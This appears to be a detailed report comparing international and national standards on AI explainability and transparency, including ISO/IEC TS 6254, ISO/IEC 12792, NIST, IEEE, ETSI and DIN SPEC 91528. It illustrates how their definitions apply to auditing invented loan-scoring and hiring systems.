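The boundary between "how" and "why" is not very sharp. For example, "Her debts pushed the predicted risk above the cut-off" partly answers both questions. The distinction still matters in practice because NIST recommends different remedies. An organisation can address poor explainability by describing how the system functions, in terms suited to the reader's role and skill, and can often address poor interpretability by describing why the system made a particular prediction.

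ISO/IEC 22989 assigns the question "why?" to explainability, whereas NIST assigns it to interpretability. In TR 29119-11 both terms concern "how": explainability is about how a system reached a given result, and interpretability is about how the underlying technology works. Under NIST's definitions, the research field called mechanistic interpretability is mostly work on explainability.

NIST also changed its own usage within about fifteen months. Its draft taxonomy from October 2021 treated all three words as matters of how people perceive a system (NIST, 2021). A system was transparent if its output was sufficient to evaluate compliance, explainable if people could easily understand how the model operated, and interpretable if they could use the output to make a meaningful decision. NIST is now revising the 2023 framework, so the definitions may change again.

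European law adds another sense, in which transparency has to make interpretation possible. Article 13 of the AI Act, as quoted in CERRE's think-tank paper *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". NIST treats transparency and interpretability as separate properties that support each other, and a system could do well on one and badly on the other.

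### Guides for engineers

Some documents from the same period focus on how to build explainable systems. IEEE 2894, published in 2024, is a guide to an architecture for explainable AI. It describes types of explanation methods, the situations each type suits, and ways to evaluate their performance. Because it is a guide, it gives certifiers little to check a system against.

IEEE's P2976 project is more ambitious. It aims to set the requirements a method or system must meet to be called explainable, with separate categories for partial and full explainability. If finished, such a standard would give certifiers the pass-or-fail test that the ISO/IEC and NIST documents lack.

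ETSI prefers the word "explicability". Its committee on securing AI published a report on the subject in 2023 and later a Technical Specification, TS 104 224. ETSI distinguishes static explicability, based on documents about a system's purpose and data, from run-time explicability, based on evidence recorded while the system operates. Both are closer to the logs and manuals of IEEE 7001 than to an explanation for an applicant to read.

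### One letter, nine definitions

Suppose the bank writes to a rejected applicant, "We declined your application mainly because your existing debts are high for your income," and she understands it. The table shows the verdict under each definition, first if debts and income drove the network's score, and then if her postcode did.

| Definition | Debts and income drove the score | Her postcode drove the score |
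|---|---|---|
| TR 29119-11, explainability | Some understanding, with no pass mark | Little or none, since what she believes is false |
| TR 29119-11, interpretability | None | None |
| ISO/IEC 22989, explainability | Satisfied | Failed |
| IR 8312, explanation | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| IR 8312, meaningful | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| IR 8312, explanation accuracy | Satisfied, in little detail | Failed |
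| IR 8312, knowledge limits | The letter cannot settle it | The letter cannot settle it |
| NIST framework, explainability | Failed: it names factors but no mechanism | Failed |
| NIST framework, interpretability | Satisfied | Doubtful: the definition does not mention truth |

Some of these verdicts are arguable. When debts and income drove the score, a lenient assessor might accept the sentence as a very crude representation of the mechanism and pass it under NIST's definition of explainability instead of failing it.

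The first column of verdicts shows that a true and clear letter can make a system explainable under ISO/IEC 22989 but not under the NIST framework. The second column shows which definitions depend on whether the letter is true. The letter is the same in both cases, so an auditor could find out whether it is true only by testing the network.

### When two contracts use one word

Two banks could buy this network under contracts that require it to be "explainable", one citing ISO/IEC 22989 and the other the NIST framework. The first bank's auditor would test whether the factors named in the letters influence the scores and whether applicants understand the letters. The second bank's auditor would need a representation of the network's mechanisms and some reason to believe it.

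The supplier could pass the first audit, fail the second, and truthfully advertise that an independent auditor had found its system explainable. A third bank reading the advertisement would not know which property the auditor had checked. The auditor also cannot reuse evidence from one job in the next, or compare suppliers whose reports use the same word. If a contract cites no document, the parties can argue after the audit about what they meant, and the supplier has an incentive to choose the definition it already meets. Citing TR 29119-11 would hardly help, because it sets no minimum level of understanding, so no system can fail.

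There is still a reasonable case for keeping several definitions. Phillips and colleagues argue that no single kind of explanation suits everyone. A developer looking for a fault needs to know how the system works, while a rejected applicant needs to know what to dispute or change. A counterfactual explanation gives the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. It can be very useful to the applicant without revealing how the network works, and it can also protect the supplier's trade secrets. A universal definition that required explanations to describe the mechanism would exclude it. Methods for measuring explanations are also still developing, and agreeing early on one definition could hold back better ones.

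These arguments support having several properties, but they are a weaker case for giving them all the same name. IR 8312 names its four principles separately, so an auditor can report on each with little risk of confusion. Renaming the properties in documents already in use would be slow, so the practical remedy is for contracts to cite the document, edition and clause. Contracts can also state who has to understand the explanation, how the auditor will test whether it is true, and what result counts as a pass, which are details that most of these definitions leave open.

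## ISO/IEC TS 6254: what counts as an explanation

ISO/IEC TS 6254, a Technical Specification published in September 2025, defines some of the terms that such a contract would need. It distinguishes the reasons a system acted on from reasons that would have been enough to reach the same decision, and it accepts both as explanations. A supplier and an auditor who overlook this distinction could agree that a loan model is explainable even though neither knows why it rejects people.

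### A guide to methods under one umbrella term

The committee SC 42 set out to describe existing methods for explaining AI systems and to help people choose among them. AI Standards Hub's *ISO/IEC CD TS 6254* dates the project's start to 11 February 2021 and its draft stage to 16 June 2023.

The aims became slightly more modest between proposal and publication. *ISO/IEC NP TS 6254*, the original proposal as posted by BSI, the British national standards body, offered "recommendations" on which methods suit which purposes, while ISO's published scope offers "guidance". In the proposal, the goal of explainability was to "improve" the trustworthiness of AI systems, but in the published introduction it is to "evaluate" it. "Evaluate" is the better word, because a clear explanation of a biased loan model does not make the model less biased, though it may help somebody find the bias.

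Under TS 6254, a system has explainability if the particular people it is meant for can understand why it behaves as it does. ISO uses the word to include what others call interpretability. According to the introduction, researchers and regulators use the two words inconsistently, and the guidance should help with legal requirements "labelled one way or another". A company can therefore use the same catalogue of methods whether it faces a rule about interpretability or one about explainability. The drawback is that the document has no separate terms for the "how" and "why" questions that NIST's framework distinguishes.

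The umbrella term does not cover transparency or AI literacy. TS 6254 defines transparency separately, using the definition from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 with one change. Appropriate information about the system must be "communicated" to the relevant people rather than "made available" to them. A supplier that described its training data on a hard-to-find page of its website might meet the old wording but would struggle to meet the new one.

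TS 6254 also defines explainability differently from ISO/IEC 22989, which requires the system itself to express the important factors. Under TS 6254, analysis and visualisation by people count too. An engineer who works out how a loan-scoring network reached a score therefore contributes to its explainability, even if the network gives no explanation itself. TS 6254 nevertheless lists ISO/IEC 22989 as a normative reference, so some of the older standard's content counts as part of the newer document. A contract that cites both should specify which definition of explainability applies.

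ISO calls its list of methods "non-exhaustive", so a supplier may use a method that the list omits. ISO says people can use the listed methods to comply with regulations, but choosing one does not prove that the resulting explanation is good or that the supplier has complied.

### From a decision to its causes

The definition of explainability depends on what counts as a "reason" and as "behaviour". ISO defines both using more basic terms, paraphrased here and applied to the bank's loan-scoring network.

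| Term | Meaning in TS 6254 | In the bank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | What the system produces to fulfil its task for a given input | "Reject" |
| Outcome | One of the options the system considers, or a candidate decision | "Approve" or "reject" |
| Output | Any information the system returns, including the decision | "Reject", with a score of 580 |
| Decision process | The steps and criteria by which the system analyses the input and chooses among the outcomes | Whatever the network computes between the application and the decision |
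| Behaviour | Any observable effect of the decision process | One rejection, or the share of applicants rejected in each district |
| Factor | Something the process takes into account that can affect the decision | The applicant's existing debts |
| Cause | Any circumstance that can lead to a given decision | Debts above a certain level, or the way the network combines debts with income |

A decision can be a category, a sentence or an image, so these terms also apply to chatbots and image generators.

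The bank can directly observe the network's behaviour, either one decision at a time or in statistics about many, but not its decision process. ISO notes that a system's models may contain this process only implicitly, as a trained network does.

Cause is the broadest of these terms and includes the absence of a factor, interactions between factors, and steps missing from the process. If the network rejected a wealthy applicant because it does not use savings in its decisions, the missing step would be a cause of the rejection, but savings would not be a factor.

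### Rationales and justifications

A rationale is information, or an analysis of it, "based on which decisions are made". A rationale for a single decision identifies one or more causes that affected the system's process of making it. A rationale can also describe a system in general by identifying causes that can affect its past or future decisions.

A justification is information, or an analysis of it, that is sufficient to choose a given decision from the possible outcomes. It identifies causes relevant to the decision but, according to an ISO note, "without assumption" about which causes affected the system's process.

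An explanation is a rationale or justification expressed in a way that humans can understand. An interpretation is a person's understanding of a rationale or justification. The engineer can reach an interpretation by reading an explanation or by studying the network directly.

A justification therefore counts as an explanation even if the system never used it. When the language model added 36 and 59 and answered 95, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. That method is sufficient to choose 95, so the model's account is a justification and, under TS 6254, an explanation of the answer. The account fails as a rationale because the Anthropic researchers found that the model used other computations.

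A justification can be useful even when it doesn't describe how a system reached its decision. Suppose a chess program chooses a move after examining millions of positions, and a grandmaster explains to an audience that the move wins a pawn. The audience learns something true and useful about the game, and few people would want a record of the search instead. Similarly, a doctor deciding whether to follow a program's recommendation may care most about whether good medical reasons support it.

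A justification worded as a rationale misleads people. "We declined your application because your debts are high" is a claim about what caused the decision, while "Your debts are high enough that our lending policy would support a rejection" is only a claim about what the policy would support. Most people who receive the first sentence will take it as the bank's actual reason, and ISO's definition of an explanation doesn't require the bank to tell them whether they have received a rationale or a justification. An auditor can ask the bank to label each explanation as one or the other, and then knows which claim to test.

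### Two kinds of black box

In its March 2025 final draft, ISO/IEC (2025) distinguishes two meanings of "black box". A closed box is a system, or a model within one, from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box lacks intrinsic interpretability. The draft labels the first a matter of access and the second a matter of explainability.

A model has intrinsic interpretability if its structure or content represents its criteria and decision process in an intelligible way. ISO notes that a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible, even to someone who can read every one of them.

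The bank's network is opaque to everybody, including its supplier. It is also a closed box to the bank if the supplier runs it on its own servers and sends back only scores. If the supplier handed over the weights, the network would no longer be a closed box, but it would be just as opaque. A simple table of points for income and debts could be closed to outsiders without being opaque, since anyone who obtained the table could follow it. When a supplier promises to "open the black box", the buyer should ask whether that means giving access to the model or making it understandable.

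ISO also separates explanations by scope. A local explanation, such as a letter to one applicant, describes how a model determined a single prediction. A global explanation, such as a list of rules, describes how the model determines its predictions in general.

Two further terms describe how well an explanation works. Behavioural accuracy is the "adequacy" between the outcomes an explanation leads to and the system's actual decisions. Simulatability is people's ability to apply the given criteria in their heads and get the output. In an AI Standards Hub discussion of the early drafts, a commenter wanted to define interpretability as something like simulatability, so that a model would be interpretable only if experts could predict its output. Adam Leon Smith, who was working on the drafts, replied that other experts would probably object that this does not hold in all cases. TS 6254 keeps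 simulatability as a separate term.

### An invented example: two rules and a postcode

Suppose the supplier of the loan network gives the bank the following account of it. All figures in this example are invented.

1. The network rejects an applicant whose debt payments exceed 40% of income.
2. It rejects an applicant who has missed a payment in the past year, and approves everyone else.

The bank applies the two rules to 1,000 past applications, and the results match the network's decisions in 94% of cases. The rules are also highly simulatable, since a clerk could apply them without a computer.

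An auditor then resubmits the 1,000 applications, changing only the postcode in each. The network reverses 300 of its decisions.

Both results can be true if applicants with heavy debts mostly live in a few districts. The network can then rely heavily on the district while the rules rely on debts, and both will give the same outcome for most real applicants. The auditor's swap breaks the link between district and debts, which almost never happens in real applications.

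Because the rules ignore postcodes, their verdicts do not change after the swap. Let *x* be the number of reversed decisions that the rules had originally got wrong, which can be at most 60. The number of matches on the altered applications is then

940 − (300 − *x*) + *x* = 640 + 2*x*,

which lies between 640 and 760. The same account thus has an agreement rate of 94% on the real applications and somewhere between 64% and 76% on the altered ones. At least 240 of the 300 reversed decisions were among those that the rules had seemed to explain.

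ISO's definition of behavioural accuracy gives no formula, pass mark or set of inputs on which to measure it. The supplier would quote 94% and could point to the words "actual decisions". The auditor could reply that the network's decisions about the altered applications were actual decisions too. Even without this dispute, a percentage is hard to interpret. If the network had approved 900 of the 1,000 original applicants, the account "it approves everyone" would have matched 90% of its decisions.

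The rules can still justify the 940 decisions they match. If an applicant's payments take up 45% of her income, the first rule is sufficient to choose rejection, whether or not the network used it. For the other 60 applicants, the rules lead to a different outcome from the network's, so they can't justify those decisions.

A rationale has to reflect how the network actually reached its decisions. For the 300 applicants whose decisions reversed, the auditor changed only the postcode, so the postcode is a cause of those decisions in ISO's sense. An honest account of the information the network used would have to name it. The supplier could argue that a rationale need only identify "one or more causes", and if debts also affected the score, a sentence about debts alone might pass as a partial rationale. But a rationale for how the network decides in general is very hard to defend if it omits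 something that can reverse 300 decisions in 1,000.

Postcode may also have influenced the 700 decisions that the swap did not reverse. A different replacement postcode might have reversed some of them, and in others the swap may have changed the score without moving it across the cut-off.

The supplier might also answer truthfully that the network never receives a postcode. ISO points out that a model's input features may differ from what a user typed in, since software may process the inputs first. Here, an earlier step could turn the postcode into a "regional default rate" and pass that to the network. An explanation that listed the features by name would then include the regional default rate, and an applicant might not realise that it was derived from her address.

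### Explanations for developers and for applicants

Clause 6 of TS 6254 sets out why different people want explanations. ISO lists users, developers, providers of AI products and platforms, system integrators, data providers, evaluators, auditors, people affected by a system's decisions, policy makers and regulators. According to the table of contents, the subclauses for eight of these roles, including auditors, start on the same page, so most can be only a few lines long.

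According to ISO, users typically want reassurance that a system's decisions are appropriate and will not cause harm. They may also want to justify their own actions to other people, or to learn about a subject. ISO's examples include a judge who wants to know how reliable a bail risk score is in the case before her, a doctor considering whether to overrule an unusual diagnosis, and a biologist looking for new causes of known illnesses.

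For developers who are trying to improve a system or deciding whether to deploy it, ISO considers explanations more useful if they refer to the system's characteristics, including its inner workings and how people developed it. An end user, such as a loan applicant, may not understand these details, so explanations for end users should emphasise what they can understand and control. Often several paths lead from the input to the output, and an explanation can focus on the inputs the user can change. In doing so, it can "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the inner workings.

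There is a good argument for this choice. A rejected applicant usually wants to know whether to appeal and what to do before he applies again. A complete account of a network with millions of weights would answer neither question, but he would have an answer to the second if he were told that smaller monthly payments would have qualified him. Every explanation leaves things out, and it is sensible to leave out what the reader cannot use. On a narrow reading, ISO permits only this kind of omission, because the inputs chosen for the explanation still lie on "influential paths". The sentence also uses "can", so it is not a recommendation.

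But an applicant cannot change his age, sex or ethnic origin, and often cannot change where he lives. These are the factors most likely to make a decision discriminatory, and an explanation that favours factors he can control will tend to omit them. The developer would know that the postcode mattered, while the person with a reason to complain would receive advice about his debts. In the invented example, he could follow that advice, pay off a loan to satisfy the first rule, and still be rejected when he applied again from the same address. An explanation can give people control only if it is faithful about the inputs it names.

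Some of ISO's examples also require faithful explanations. The biologist would learn nothing about the causes of an illness from a plausible account that the model did not use. Clause 5 lists three objectives that explainability can serve: identifying the causes of an incorrect decision, ensuring that the system decided for the right reasons, and strengthening confidence in the system. The first two require a rationale, but a justification alone can strengthen confidence, whether or not that confidence is warranted.

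The drafters had stricter definitions available than the ones they published. In January 2023, 21 people from industry, government, civil society and academia attended a workshop on the early drafts, according to the AI Standards Hub. They proposed defining explainability, in its technical sense, as a system's capability "to correctly produce the reasons for its own behavior". The Hub's *Output from workshop on ISO/IEC standards for AI transparency and explainability* shows that they also wanted the definition of transparency to specify "faithful" information, and afterwards argued about whether "truthful" would be stronger. The published definitions of explainability, transparency and explanation do not include "correctly", "faithful" or "truthful".

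Some researchers still want correctness in the definition. Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, found that no universally applicable definition of an explainable system exists, so they compared several from software engineering and combined them. In their version, an explanation is information that helps a representative member of a target group understand something, in a given context and with a given goal. Their example is a smart coffee machine, whose owner, maintenance workers and software developers all need to know different things, which fits ISO's point that the audience matters. But after working through the requirements for building such systems, they propose adding the quality of explanations, and hence their correctness, to the definition. They see a common set of terms as a step towards certifying or auditing explainable systems.

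Requiring every explanation to be correct would exclude the grandmaster's commentary, which seems a pity. For loans and similar decisions, a workable compromise would be to let the bank simplify as much as it likes, provided that each factor it names affected the decision and that it discloses any factor outside the applicant's control that would have reversed it. TS 6254 does not impose this rule, but someone drafting a contract could take most of the wording for it from the specification's definition of a rationale.

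### The catalogue of methods

The free preview of TS 6254 ends early in the subclause on AI users, so only a detailed contents list is public for the method catalogue and the annexes. That list still shows how ISO organises the field. The catalogue, clause 9, takes up about 25 pages and divides the methods into four main families, with a short addition on explaining data.

**Empirical analysis** studies a system through its results. The headings are fine-grained evaluation, error analysis, analysis-oriented datasets, ablation and known trends. The bank could break down the error rate by type of applicant (fine-grained evaluation) and look for a pattern among good borrowers whom the network rejected (error analysis). The auditor's 1,000 altered applications are a dataset built for analysis. Ablation means removing an input or a component and observing what changes.

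**Post hoc methods** are the largest family and take up about nine pages. They explain a model by analysing it after its training or development. ISO divides them into local and global methods. LIME is a well-known local method, and the supplier's two rules could have come from a global one. The document's list of abbreviations includes the contrastive explanations method, which looks for the smallest set of features that must be present, and the smallest set that must be absent, for a model to give its answer.

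**Inherently interpretable components** make it unnecessary to reconstruct reasons afterwards. ISO divides them into legible models, meaningful models and models with explicit knowledge. A table that assigns points for income and debts would be a simple example. A bank might lose some predictive accuracy by switching to such a table, although the loss is often small for tabular loan data.

**Architecture- and task-driven methods** change how the system works, or its inputs and outputs, so that the reasons for its outputs are easier to see. With multi-step processing, for example, the bank could replace a single network with two components, one that estimates an applicant's spare income and another that turns this estimate into a risk score. Staff could then inspect the income estimate. Other methods in this category use informative features, richer inputs or richer outputs.

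Two methods in this last family have similar names but offer very different assurance. In rationale-based processing, the decision depends on the rationale. For example, a program might first select three sentences from a medical record and then make its diagnosis from those sentences alone. The other sentences could affect the diagnosis only by influencing the selection. In "rationale generation as auxiliary output", a system produces its reasons alongside the decision. A language model that gives an answer and then describes how it got there is doing something of this kind, and nothing in the arrangement ensures that the description is true. Under ISO's definition, an output that named the wrong causes would not be a rationale, even if the supplier called it one.

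The families overlap, and a careful supplier could use several. The bank might build an interpretable model, test it with altered applications and still use a post hoc tool to draft its letters. The later discussion of evidence covers where research on a network's internal computations belongs in this scheme.

### Choosing a method

Clause 8 is a taxonomy for matching methods to needs. It groups properties under what the audience needs, the form of the explanation, the technical approach and the technical constraints. Annex B illustrates the properties of methods across ten pages.

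The table applies some of ISO's properties to two readers of explanations about the loan network. The entries are illustrations and do not come from the specification.

| Property | Rejected applicant | Engineer maintaining the network |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise of the audience | No statistical training | Trained in machine learning |
| Activity | Deciding whether to appeal | Finding a fault |
| Scope of information | Her own decision | All decisions, or one group where errors are common |
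| Completeness | The main factors | Every factor with a measurable effect |
| Depth | Which parts of the application mattered | How the network combined them |
| Form | A short text | Numbers, charts and an interactive tool |

The other forms of explanation in ISO/IEC TS 6254 are structured explanations and examples, such as showing an applicant the details of a similar person who qualified. The remaining needs concern the reasoning path and whether an explanation is implicit or explicit.

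Technical constraints can rule out a method even when it suits the audience. Genericity is how many kinds of model a method works on. "Transparency requirements" in this clause presumably refers to how much of the model a method needs to see. If the supplier provides the network as a closed box, the bank can alter applications and compare scores, but it cannot use a method that traces signals back through the weights. Display requirements also limit the choice, since an interactive chart is little use in a posted letter.

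The taxonomy would help a buyer write a much better specification than "the system shall be explainable". However, it has no heading for faithfulness, so a buyer who worked through the headings one by one could describe the desired explanation in detail and still forget to require that it be true. Asking for completeness would not cover this, because a list of factors can look complete and still be wrong.

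### Testing explanations from design to retirement

Clause 7 covers an AI system's life cycle, from inception through design, verification, deployment and operation to retirement. For several of these stages, ISO separates work on the "explainability component", the part that produces explanations, from the contribution explanations make to the rest of the work.

The separation is most useful in verification and validation, where one subclause covers evaluating the explainability component and another covers how explainability contributes to evaluation. In the loan example, the bank evaluates the explanation when it checks the two rules against altered applications. It uses the explanation to evaluate the network when it reads the rules to decide whether the network treats people fairly. If the bank did only the second, it would find two reasonable rules about debts and missed payments, conclude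 that the network was fair, and never learn about the postcodes. The order of the subclauses is sensible because an explanation is poor evidence until it has been tested.

Evaluating the component is also the longest topic in the clause, at only about two pages. The contents list includes no particular tests or pass marks. A supplier has to measure both whether people understand an explanation and whether it accurately describes the model, which NIST's principles also treat as separate questions. The bank could ask applicants to predict how a change to their application would affect the decision, then check those predictions against the network's output.

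The clause then covers the stages after deployment, which are operation and monitoring, continuous validation, and re-evaluation. These stages matter because explanations can go out of date. If the supplier retrained the network on new loans, the 94% match would apply only to the old network, even if the two rules still sounded reasonable. A contract could require the supplier to repeat the tests after every update.

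### Cautions about persuasive explanations

Annex C covers concerns and limitations in about four pages. It is informative, so it contains no requirements, but the stakeholders' objectives in clause 6 are subject to it. The March 2025 draft has more detailed headings.

The first group concerns cognitive biases, such as confirmation bias. A loan officer who distrusts applicants from a certain district may accept an explanation that agrees with her and question one that does not. People can also read too much into an explanation or misunderstand it. Another heading, "Abhor a vacuum", probably refers to the habit of filling gaps with guesses. An applicant who receives two of the five factors behind a decision may well invent the rest.

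A second group concerns "excessive persuasion", including the effects of persuasive explanations and how these vary with the audience's expertise. The two invented rules would be very persuasive because they are short, match common sense and agree with the network 94% of the time. An experienced statistician might ask about inputs that the rules leave out, but most applicants would not. This concern is in some tension with clause 6, because an explanation optimised for comprehension at the expense of faithfulness is likely to persuade people more than it should. The clause 5 objective of "strengthening the confidence in the system" has the same problem unless someone first checks that the confidence is warranted.

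The annex also covers security and privacy. Detailed explanations can show dishonest applicants which answers to change, and an example-based explanation might reveal another customer's finances. A last group of cautions concerns communication, including ease of use, trust, information overload and explanations that one program passes to another through a software interface. Some of these cautions conflict, as when shortening a letter to prevent overload leaves more gaps for the applicant to fill.

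### Reception since publication

The public response so far consists mostly of official notices. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) lists TS 6254 among the year's publications on trustworthiness. In the United States, INCITS (2026), which develops national IT standards, adopted the text without changes. Detailed reviews by people who have applied the specification to a real system are hard to find, so its usefulness in practice is largely unknown.

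BSI announced the document in Britain under the title *Making AI Systems Decision-Making Transparent*, and described explainability as essential to public trust in fields such as healthcare, finance and criminal justice. It cited its own research from the year before, in which 62% of people wanted a standard way to flag concerns or inaccuracies in AI tools. Those people were asking for a complaints procedure, which an explanation can support but not replace. The title is unfortunate, because TS 6254 explicitly leaves transparency out of what it means by explainability.

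## ISO/IEC 12792: what to disclose about an AI system

SC 42 developed a separate International Standard on transparency, ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025). It lists kinds of information that people may want about an AI system, from the product's purpose to the pay of the people who labelled its training data. It takes its definition of transparency from the vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989.

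SC 42 prepared the text with the European committee JTC 21, and CEN and CENELEC adopted it "without any modification". According to ISO/IEC, standards bodies in 34 countries had until May 2026 to make it a national standard and withdraw conflicting ones. Adoption does not make it a harmonised standard, and the European transparency drafts written for the AI Act are separate documents.

The original proposal, as posted by BSI, suggested annexes with a ready-made "form" for each type of stakeholder. The forms would follow the example of Google's Model Cards, IBM's FactSheets and Microsoft's Transparency Notes, which are short documents in a fixed layout that describe a model or service. The published standard's annex of example templates is about a page long, so a company that wants a form will probably have to design or borrow one.

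### Four levels of information

| Level | What it describes | Some of the elements |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The society and environment around the system | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental disclosures |
| System | The whole product | Intended purposes, precluded uses, logging and storing |
| Model | A model inside the product | Dependence on other models, compute hardware, functional correctness |
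| Dataset | A collection of data, as an item in its own right | Provenance, biases and limitations, maintenance |

Datasets have their own level because several systems can reuse the same one.

Many of these elements are easy to check. For example, ISO/IEC define power usage effectiveness as a data centre's total energy consumption divided by the consumption of its computing equipment, so an auditor can compare a supplier's figure with meter readings. An auditor can also easily check whether the supplier has listed precluded uses, and a buyer can use that list to rule out an unsuitable product immediately.

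### The elements nearest to a model's workings

The free preview of the standard stops partway through clause 5, so the later clauses are public only as headings and a few references to them. Judging by the headings, clause 9, on the model level, is for basic descriptions of the model rather than findings about what a network computes, although ISO/IEC describe it as covering the "internal functioning of the system". Clause 9.4, on technical characteristics, covers the type of technology, the features extracted from input data, the algorithm, the procedure for building the model, and the hyperparameters, which are settings the developer chooses before training, such as the number of layers. The first four of these subclauses all start on the same page, so most can be only a few lines long, while the system's environmental context gets about three pages.

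The word "feature" is likely to cause confusion. ISO/IEC define it as a "measurable property of an object or event", such as an applicant's income. In mechanistic interpretability, a feature is usually a pattern that a network formed during training, like the one for Texas that the Anthropic researchers swapped for California. A note to the ISO/IEC definition says that feature representations are "designed" to contain all useful information, which fits inputs chosen by an engineer much better than learned patterns. A looser reading of the heading could include learned patterns, since a network does extract them from its input. Under the narrower reading, a supplier could list every feature without knowing any of the patterns its network had learned.

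Suppose two banks train loan-scoring networks with the same algorithm, hyperparameters and input features, but one uses the records of a lender that avoided certain districts. Their entries under 9.4 would be identical, even if only one network had learned to penalise certain postcodes. The entries under 9.5, on the data used, would differ and might make an auditor suspicious, but she would still have to test the networks to find out what each had learned.

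At the system level, ISO/IEC 12792 connects clause 8.6, "Access to internal elements", with releasing source code. An auditor could learn from an entry here what she may inspect, which matters a great deal if she wants to run her own analysis. But a model that is no longer a closed box in the sense of TS 6254 may still be opaque.

### What a company can leave out

ISO/IEC call the elements useful to consider "in at least some cases" and give several reasons for omitting one:

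- It may not exist for this type of system. A program that analyses images may have no language variety to report.
- It may be impossible to provide. The maker of an entirely new kind of system has no alternative to compare it with.
- It may conflict with the purpose. Somebody who collects recordings of elderly women with a speech disorder does not need a sample of the whole population.
- Disclosure may be inappropriate. Publishing data labellers' pay could invade their privacy, a contract could forbid naming a dataset's funder, and releasing source code is "not appropriate if it includes proprietary code".

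An organisation can also weigh the costs and benefits of each element and decide how much transparency its use case needs.

Most of this is sensible, since a list meant to cover every AI system will include items that do not apply to a particular one. But the exception for proprietary code is very wide, because most commercial software contains some. It also treats publishing code and showing it to an auditor as the same thing, though a company with good reasons not to publish its code may still be able to show it to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. The cost-benefit test has a weakness too, because the organisation applying it bears most of the costs of disclosure, while many of the benefits go to other people.

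### What an auditor can insist on

An auditor who relies only on ISO/IEC 12792 can insist on very little. The public clauses mostly describe what companies "can" do, and a company that omits an element can reply that the element did not apply. According to the introduction, transparency helps an auditor assess whether a system meets "conformity requirements", but those requirements have to come from a law, a contract or another standard. Serwano's BSI post about the draft, *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, describes it as a starting point for further work, not meant as a detailed analysis of transparency.

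The standard is more useful as a source of wording. A contract might include the sentence "The supplier shall disclose the elements in 8.4.4, 8.4.6 and 10.3, and shall give a written reason for every other element of clauses 7 to 10 that it omits." An auditor could then insist on the functional limitations, the precluded uses and the provenance of the data, and could challenge weak reasons for omissions. The glossary defines "scope of attestation" as what a certificate covers. A buyer can use the term to ask whether a supplier's certificate applies to the model or only to the management system.

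### A hiring tool built on someone else's model

ISO/IEC made the taxonomy modular because few companies now build every part of an AI product themselves. One system's documentation can refer to all or part of another's.

The table uses the invented example of a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants. The company has downloaded an open-weight language model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights, and uses it to turn each CV into a list of numbers. A small ranking model, which the company trained on 40,000 past applications, turns these numbers into a score. The first four rows of the table follow ISO/IEC's example of a general-purpose model inside a larger system, and the last two apply the rest of the taxonomy.

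| Part of the documentation | What the company does | Possible content |
|---|---|---|
| System level, for the hiring tool | Writes it anew | The tool ranks applicants for office jobs, and clients must not use it to reject anyone automatically |
| Model level, for the language model | Refers to the developer's documentation | Architecture, training procedure, hyperparameters |
| Model level, for the ranking model | Writes it anew | Inputs, training procedure, accuracy |
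| System level, for the language model | Drops whatever is irrelevant | Advice on using the model for translation |
| Dataset level, for the past applications | Writes it anew | Which employers supplied them, and who made the original decisions |
| Context level | Writes it anew | Effects on applicants and on recruiters' work |

This saves a lot of effort. If twenty companies build hiring tools on the same language model, the model's developer documents it once, and an auditor who has read that documentation can go straight to the new parts of each tool.

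The company could drop information that matters. Functional limitations belong to the system level, so a warning that the language model is less reliable on CVs by non-native speakers would be in the part that the company may discard. ISO/IEC's example of irrelevant information is advice about other uses of the model, and dropping this warning would go well beyond what the rule is meant to allow. But the company decides what is irrelevant, so an auditor should read the developer's original documentation as well as the company's version.

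If the company trains the language model further on CVs, the weights change, and the developer's documentation no longer describes the company's model. The sensible course is to treat the result as a custom model and write new documentation for it.

The company also inherits any gaps in the developer's documentation. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, notes that documentation quality varies considerably between providers and that average scores fell in recent editions of a yearly transparency index. It argues that poor documentation shifts the work of assessing risks from the provider to the institution that adopts the model. Here that work would fall partly on the company and partly on the employers who buy its hiring tool.

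### From a legal duty to a requirement for one system

The hiring company still has to decide which elements the law requires and how to present them. The German standards institute DIN published a method for this in August 2026, *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems* (DIN SPEC 91528; Meyer-Vitali, Martin Pena et al., 2026). The 78-page document is free from DIN.

A DIN SPEC needs less agreement than a full standard. Under the business plan for this one (DIN, 2024), a temporary consortium decided by simple majority and published no draft for public comment. Members included the research centre DFKI, Deutsche Bank and the testing organisation TÜV AI.Lab. According to the plan, the AI Act, the OECD's framework and the existing ISO and IEEE standards differ over what a company should disclose and lack uniform terminology.

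The method consists of eight guiding questions, each with a list of categories for the answers. DIN work through the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including the items in Article 13, and add examples such as a skin-diagnosis app and a robot that assembles products alongside people. For the hiring tool, the answers might look like this:

| Guiding question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
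| Which content? | What a score means, and for which jobs the tool is less accurate |
| Why? | So that recruiters know when to overrule it |
| Which impact? | A good applicant may miss an interview |
| Who from? | The company that sells the tool |
| Who to? | Recruiters at the client |
| How? | In the instructions, and in a note beside each score |
| When? | Before first use and after every update |
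| Which context? | Hiring for office jobs in the EU |

After answering the questions, the company could restate Article 13's duty to let deployers interpret the output as a specific requirement, such as "The tool shall display, beside each score, its error rate for that type of job, and the company shall recalculate the rate after every update." An auditor can check this requirement much more easily than the original duty.

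If the company had chosen "the main reasons for the score" as the content, the questions would have led to an equally tidy requirement but no method for finding the true reasons. Meyer-Vitali and colleagues acknowledge that the complexity and "inherent opacity" of many current systems make transparency difficult. They also say that transparency is not an end in itself and should help people make informed decisions about using a system, which is a good reason to start from the recruiter's decision rather than from a list of available facts.

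### NIST's templates

In the United States, NIST is preparing something closer to the forms that ISO/IEC 12792 lacks. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from July, sets out one template for datasets and one for models. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the last. It intends to submit the final version to INCITS, which could propose it to SC 42 as a new international project.

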